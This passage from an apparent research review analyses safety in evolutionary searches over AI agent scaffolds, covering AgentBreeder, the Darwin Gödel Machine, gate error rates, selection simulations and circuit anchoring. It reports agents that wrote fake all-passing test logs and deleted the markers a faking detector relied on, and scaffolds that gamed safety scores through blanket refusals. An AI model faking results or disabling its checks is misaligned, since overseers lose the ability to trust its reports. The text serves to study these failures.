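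On a travel-planning benchmark, MOAE beat the unmodified agent on all three objectives with each of three language models. It also beat a weighted objective on task performance and quality of steps. The safety result is partly due to the final rule, which falls back on the first attempt if every later one scored worse. Because this rule applies only at the end, it can't undo an attempt that has already sent somebody's data to a stranger. The design therefore suits simulations better than live accounts.

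### AgentBreeder

*AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) uses Pareto selection in a search with an archive. The variants are scaffolds that organise several calls to GPT-4o mini into something like a debate or a panel of experts. The search starts from seven human-designed scaffolds and runs for 20 generations.

1. Test the new scaffolds on a capability benchmark and on 100 harmful prompts that use tricks to get past a model's refusals. A model judges the answers using questions based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.
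2. Group all the scaffolds found so far by the similarity of their names and code.
3. Within each group, find the scaffolds that no other member dominates. These are the possible parents.
4. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet modify one parent or combine two, until there are ten new scaffolds.

The groups work like the cells in MAP-Elites, except that one group can have several elites. A slow, cautious debate and a quick, careless one can both produce offspring.

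Rosser and Foerster ran the search once with each of three capability benchmarks and tested the resulting scaffolds on new questions. The table compares the safest starting scaffold with the evolved scaffold that had the best combined scores. Helpfulness is the score on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a scaffold still answers ordinary questions.

| Capability benchmark | Capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
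|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 71.4% → 62.0% | 40.8% → 86.0% | 85.2% → 83.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 79.2% → 84.0% | 40.8% → 84.4% | 85.2% → 76.0% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 30.8% → 36.8% | 40.8% → 49.2% | 85.2% → 86.8% |

The paper's headline result is a 79.4% average gain in safety, the mean of the relative gains in its three runs (111%, 107% and 21%). It also reports that capability held steady or rose, by as much as 21% on GPQA. But a different scaffold, with a helpfulness of only 57.6%, produced the GPQA gain. On reading comprehension, the safe scaffold scored 16 points below the best starting scaffold.

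The safety gain also depends on an uncertain baseline. One starting scaffold, which assigns roles to its agents, scored 18.0% for safety in this experiment. In another experiment in the same paper, it gave harmful answers to 46.4% of the same kind of prompts, which is a safety score of 53.6%. The stated error margins are about six points, too small for sampling noise to explain the difference. If 53.6% is right, this was the safest starting scaffold and the average gain falls to about 37%.

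Some evolved scaffolds gamed the safety score. One scored 95.2% on safety by giving a stock refusal to any question outside its subject, and its helpfulness fell to 49.6%. Rosser and Foerster excluded such scaffolds when they chose the best ones. The search may have encouraged stock refusals, since one of the edits Claude could be prompted to make was adding a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects harmful behaviour.

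That list of edits also makes it hard to attribute the gains to selection. The search used seven safety instructions, such as adding an agent to oversee ethics, only when it rewarded safety, so the modifications changed along with the selection criterion.

The capability-only runs show what happened to safety when nobody selected for it. The table gives the safety score of the scaffold that did best on each capability benchmark. It includes winners from ADAS, an earlier search that also ignored safety.

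| Capability benchmark | Best starting scaffold listed | AgentBreeder, capability only | ADAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 31.2% | 39.4% | 57.0% |
| MMLU | 17.8% | 58.0% | 76.4% |
| GPQA | 55.6% | 43.8% | 61.0% |

Five of the six winners were safer than the starting scaffold and one was less safe. Rosser and Foerster conclude that leaving safety out of the objective doesn't push safety strongly in either direction. Six winners are too few to settle this, but they are evidence against the claim that selecting for capability always erodes safety. The results also show that scaffolds built around the same weights can differ in safety by tens of points.

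The increases may not reflect better judgement, though. The paper gives no helpfulness scores for these six scaffolds. A scaffold tuned to multiple-choice questions might answer a harmful prompt with a single letter, which a judge could count as safe.

Selecting on two scores can also produce a variant that overfits the search tasks. In *Harmony Harness*, a variant that rewrote the whole scaffold as one block scored 35.0 on a combined measure of working and secure code, compared with 43.3 for the scaffold it was meant to improve. Variants that evolved the parts separately reached 58.3.

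### When an edit disables the detector

A model can game a safety score by giving a stock refusal, without tampering with the measurement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's side experiment on faked tool use, some agents went further and disabled the measurement.

Some agents claimed to have run tests on their code when they had not. Each wrote a log that looked like the output of a test run in which everything passed. The log then became part of its language model's context, so the agent carried on as if its code had passed. The log would also have misled anyone else who read it.

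The developers built a score to detect the faking and ran the search to improve that score. According to Sakana AI's summary of the project, many of the resulting edits made agents less likely to fake their tool use. But some agents removed the markers that the detector relied on, despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. Those agents then scored as successful although the faking had not stopped. Because the system records every change, the developers could trace what had happened.

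A real fix and a missing marker both raise the score, so the search selects for either one. If deleting a marker is the easier edit, the search is likely to find it sooner, and every descendant will inherit a broken detector. This can happen without any agent intending to deceive.

Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the choice of parents out of the agents' reach, but the agents could evidently reach the markers. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a system that keeps all its safeguards in parts the agent cannot modify. These safeguards include the interface through which the agent acts, a check that accepts only edits to the scaffold, and a scan of test runs for signs of gaming. The paper also recommends that people review the evolved code before using it.

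This would prevent an agent from deleting a marker, but not AgentBreeder's stock refusals, which raised the safety score without changing the code that computed it. A protected detector still needs a second measure, such as helpfulness, to check whether a high score reflects the intended behavior.

### What a gate lets through

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* suggests requiring each agent in its search to pass safety tests before it can write the next one. How much such a gate helps depends on its error rates and on which of the passing variants the search then selects.

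Suppose a search produces 1,000 variants, of which 50 are unsafe. The gate passes 10% of the unsafe variants and 95% of the safe ones. Suppose also that the unsafe survivors are ten times as likely as the safe ones to reach the top scores, perhaps because they cheat on the benchmark.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gate | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| After the gate | 5 | about 903 | 0.6% |
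| Among the top scorers | 50 parts | about 903 parts | 5.2% |

In the last row, each unsafe survivor counts ten times because it is ten times as likely to win. The same calculation in terms of odds is

odds that a winner is unsafe = odds before the gate × (0.10 / 0.95) × 10

The gate divides the odds that a variant is unsafe by 9.5 and selection multiplies them by 10, so the winners are about as likely to be unsafe as untested variants. A team that inspects the archive would find that 0.6% of it is unsafe, but a top scorer it deploys has about a 5% chance of being unsafe.

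The gate is still well worth having, since without it 34% of the winners would be unsafe. The tenfold advantage is an assumption, and nobody has measured it in a real search. If unsafe variants had no advantage, 0.6% of the winners would be unsafe.

Measured error rates can be worse than those in the example. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning, flags suspicious patterns and has a language model check them. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. A gate with those error rates would pass about 15 of the 50 unsafe variants, and with the same tenfold advantage, unsafe variants would make up about 15% of the winners. The monitor judged single runs, and a gate could do better by running each variant many times.

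The monitor caught about 90% of failures when agents had changed their instructions or memory, but only 54.8% when they had changed their tools. A faulty tool can do harm even when the reasoning of the agent that calls it looks harmless. The monitor's weakness on tool changes would matter for searches that edit scaffolds.

Variants that fall short of a safety requirement can also pass the test by chance. *DarwinX* (2026) notes that repeated runs of the same agent on the same tasks give different results, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. Suppose a gate requires a model to refuse at least 95% of 200 requests. A child with a true refusal rate of 94% will pass about 34% of the time. If the search produces three such children, the chance that at least one passes is about 71%, and any that pass can then become parents.

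Testing every variant twice helps only if the second test makes different mistakes. If the errors are independent, a second round with the same error rates cuts the unsafe share of the winners from 5.2% to 0.6%. If the same five unsafe variants pass both times, for example because they recognise the style of the prompts, the second round removes only safe variants and raises the unsafe share to 5.5%.

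### Passing the same test for many generations

A test that never changes can become less informative as a search goes on, because each round of selection favours whatever passes it. Eicher studied this problem by simulating beliefs whose true value the test doesn't measure.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its test signal is positive and its true value is negative. The beliefs have no intentions, so the word describes only this mismatch. In the simplest version, signal and value follow bell curves centred on zero with a correlation of ρ, and the deceptive share at the start is

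deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The formula comes from geometry. If each belief is a point plotted from two independent bell-curve draws, the points spread evenly in every direction around the centre. The deceptive beliefs fill a wedge, and their share is the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. The wedge is a quarter of the circle when ρ is 0 and narrows to nothing as ρ rises to 1.

| Correlation ρ | Deceptive, of all beliefs | Deceptive, of beliefs with a positive signal |
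|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The last column follows because half of all beliefs have a positive signal. If selection removed every belief with a negative signal and did nothing else, the deceptive share would double. At ρ = 0.8, it would rise from 10% to 20% without selection preferring a deceptive belief to a good one with the same signal.

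In a more elaborate version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign and deceptive beliefs both had an average signal of 0.7, but the average true value was +0.7 for benign beliefs and −0.7 for deceptive ones. Neutral beliefs had a signal of 0.2 and a value of 0.1. Deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population when they started at 10%, and 55% when they started at 50%.

The test didn't distinguish the benign cluster from the deceptive one, so selection favoured both over the neutral beliefs. But the jump from 10% to 32% overstates the change, because the 10% includes only the deceptive cluster, while the 32% includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value. Some neutral beliefs probably met that definition from the start, since their average value was so close to zero.

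Eicher then tried several ways to improve the outcome, comparing each with a baseline in which the test and models did not change. "Changing tests" adds questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs and drops redundant ones. "Better detection" gradually raises the correlation between signal and value. Mutation replaces some of a child's beliefs with others.

| Change from the baseline | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
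|---|---|---|---|
| Changing tests | no clear change | −0.060 | not stated |
| Better detection | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) | −4.4 points |
| Both, with mutation | no clear change | +0.122 | −8.7 points |

Of the scenarios Eicher tried, only the combination of better detection, changing tests and mutation clearly raised true value without lowering the test score. A plausible explanation is that better detection rewards the right beliefs, changing tests stop the population from settling on a few beliefs that happen to pass, and mutation supplies alternatives. Changing the tests without improving detection made things worse, perhaps because the new questions disturbed the population but were no better at separating good beliefs from bad ones.

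The simulation doesn't show that all the ingredients are necessary, because Eicher didn't test them in pairs. Better detection and mutation might do as well without tests that change. Eicher also concludes that the combination improved fitness (the test score), but the results show no significant change (−0.006). A lower score isn't always a loss, since scores should fall if a better test exposes beliefs that an easier one rewarded.

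These simulations use abstract beliefs and no language model. In them, beliefs act independently, their effects add up, and true value has no influence on which models reproduce. Real models can behave differently when they recognise a test, which a belief with a fixed signal can't do. The numbers therefore can't be used to estimate how quickly selection would produce real agents that pass a gate without being safe.

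*Evolution Under Fire* (2026) applies the idea of changing tests to real agents. It first searches for better scaffolds on a fixed benchmark, then evolves attacks that expose weaknesses in the strongest ones and uses those attacks to guide further search. A scaffold must still be useful at its tasks to become a parent, so it can't look safer by doing less. Unlike Eicher's test-givers, the system can check an attack by running it to see whether the agent fails.

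### Protecting refusal during training

Tests detect damage that a modification has already caused. Liu and colleagues measured how much self-training reduces refusal in models, then developed a method called circuit anchoring that tries to prevent such damage.

It starts from the small set of internal features that drive refusal. To find them, a separate network called a transcoder picks out the model's features, and the method calculates for each one

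attribution = (how fast the log-probability of refusing changes with the feature) × (how active the feature is)

The safety circuit consists of the features with a high average attribution across harmful prompts. Liu and colleagues traced 1,429 prompts from three datasets and kept the features common to all three, so that the circuit would not depend on one style of request.

Training then maximises

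task objective − λ × anchor loss

where the anchor loss measures how far the circuit's activity has moved from its original level, and λ sets how much that matters. In one approximation that the paper uses, a feature whose activity moves by d adds d²/2σ² to the loss, where σ is its normal spread. If σ is 1 and a feature's activity falls from 3 to 2, the loss rises by 0.5. With λ = 0.8, the penalty is 0.4, so an update that causes this shift pays off only if it improves the task objective by more than 0.4.

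Anchoring is therefore also a weighted objective, but it is applied inside the model during training instead of to finished variants. It penalizes damage to refusal but doesn't rule it out, and features outside the circuit can change without penalty.

Liu and colleagues report that anchored models kept refusing more than 95% of harmful requests across three small models and two self-training methods. They also tested a larger model and a much longer run.

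| Test | Refusals, unprotected | Refusals, anchored | Capability, unprotected | Capability, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.9% | 98.5% | 64.7% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.2% | 95.8% | 45.8% | 45.4% |

Capability scores were less than half a point lower in both tests. Liu and colleagues also tried an ordinary safety reward, which penalises unsafe answers during training. It prevented only part of the loss of refusal and slowed capability gains.

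Another drawback of anchoring is that the model starts refusing harmless requests when λ is large, which the capability scores don't measure. Liu and colleagues say only that it refused fewer than 18% of 1,000 ordinary requests at their recommended setting, which could still mean about one in six. That setting is unclear, since the paper gives λ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The 0.8 seems more likely, because refusals of harmful requests had only reached about 90% at λ = 0.5.

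The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. If the anchor loss is at most ε, then

change in the average probability of refusing ≤ C√ε

for some constant C. The guarantee is conditional, because nothing ensures that training will keep the anchor loss small. The paper doesn't give a value for C, so the formula can't tell a team how many refusals it might lose. The square root also makes the bound slow to tighten. Cutting the loss to a hundredth of its size makes the bound only ten times stricter.

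The proof also assumes that the probability of refusing depends only on the anchored features, and in the same way before and after training. This is hard to accept, because the Llama model still refused many requests with those features switched off, so other parts of the model contribute too. Training could also change how later layers respond to the anchored features without changing the features themselves. The measured results are therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

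Both the guarantee and the measurements cover only refusal. The circuit consists of features that raise the probability of refusing harmful prompts, so there is no reason to expect that anchoring it would also protect honest reporting or staying within authorised scope. Anchoring those behaviours would require finding their features first, and examples of an agent lying about its tests are harder to collect than examples of a model refusing to help with a crime.

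Nobody has reported using anchoring in a search that also selects among variants. If some anchored children still lost refusals and scored higher as a result, selection would favour them, so the search would still need to test whether its children refuse.

Anchoring also doesn't help with searches that edit only the scaffold. The AFlow workflow, for instance, lowered refusals with the model's weights unchanged. For these searches, the closest equivalent is to keep permission checks and logging in code that the agent can't edit. This works only for safeguards someone has thought to write as code.
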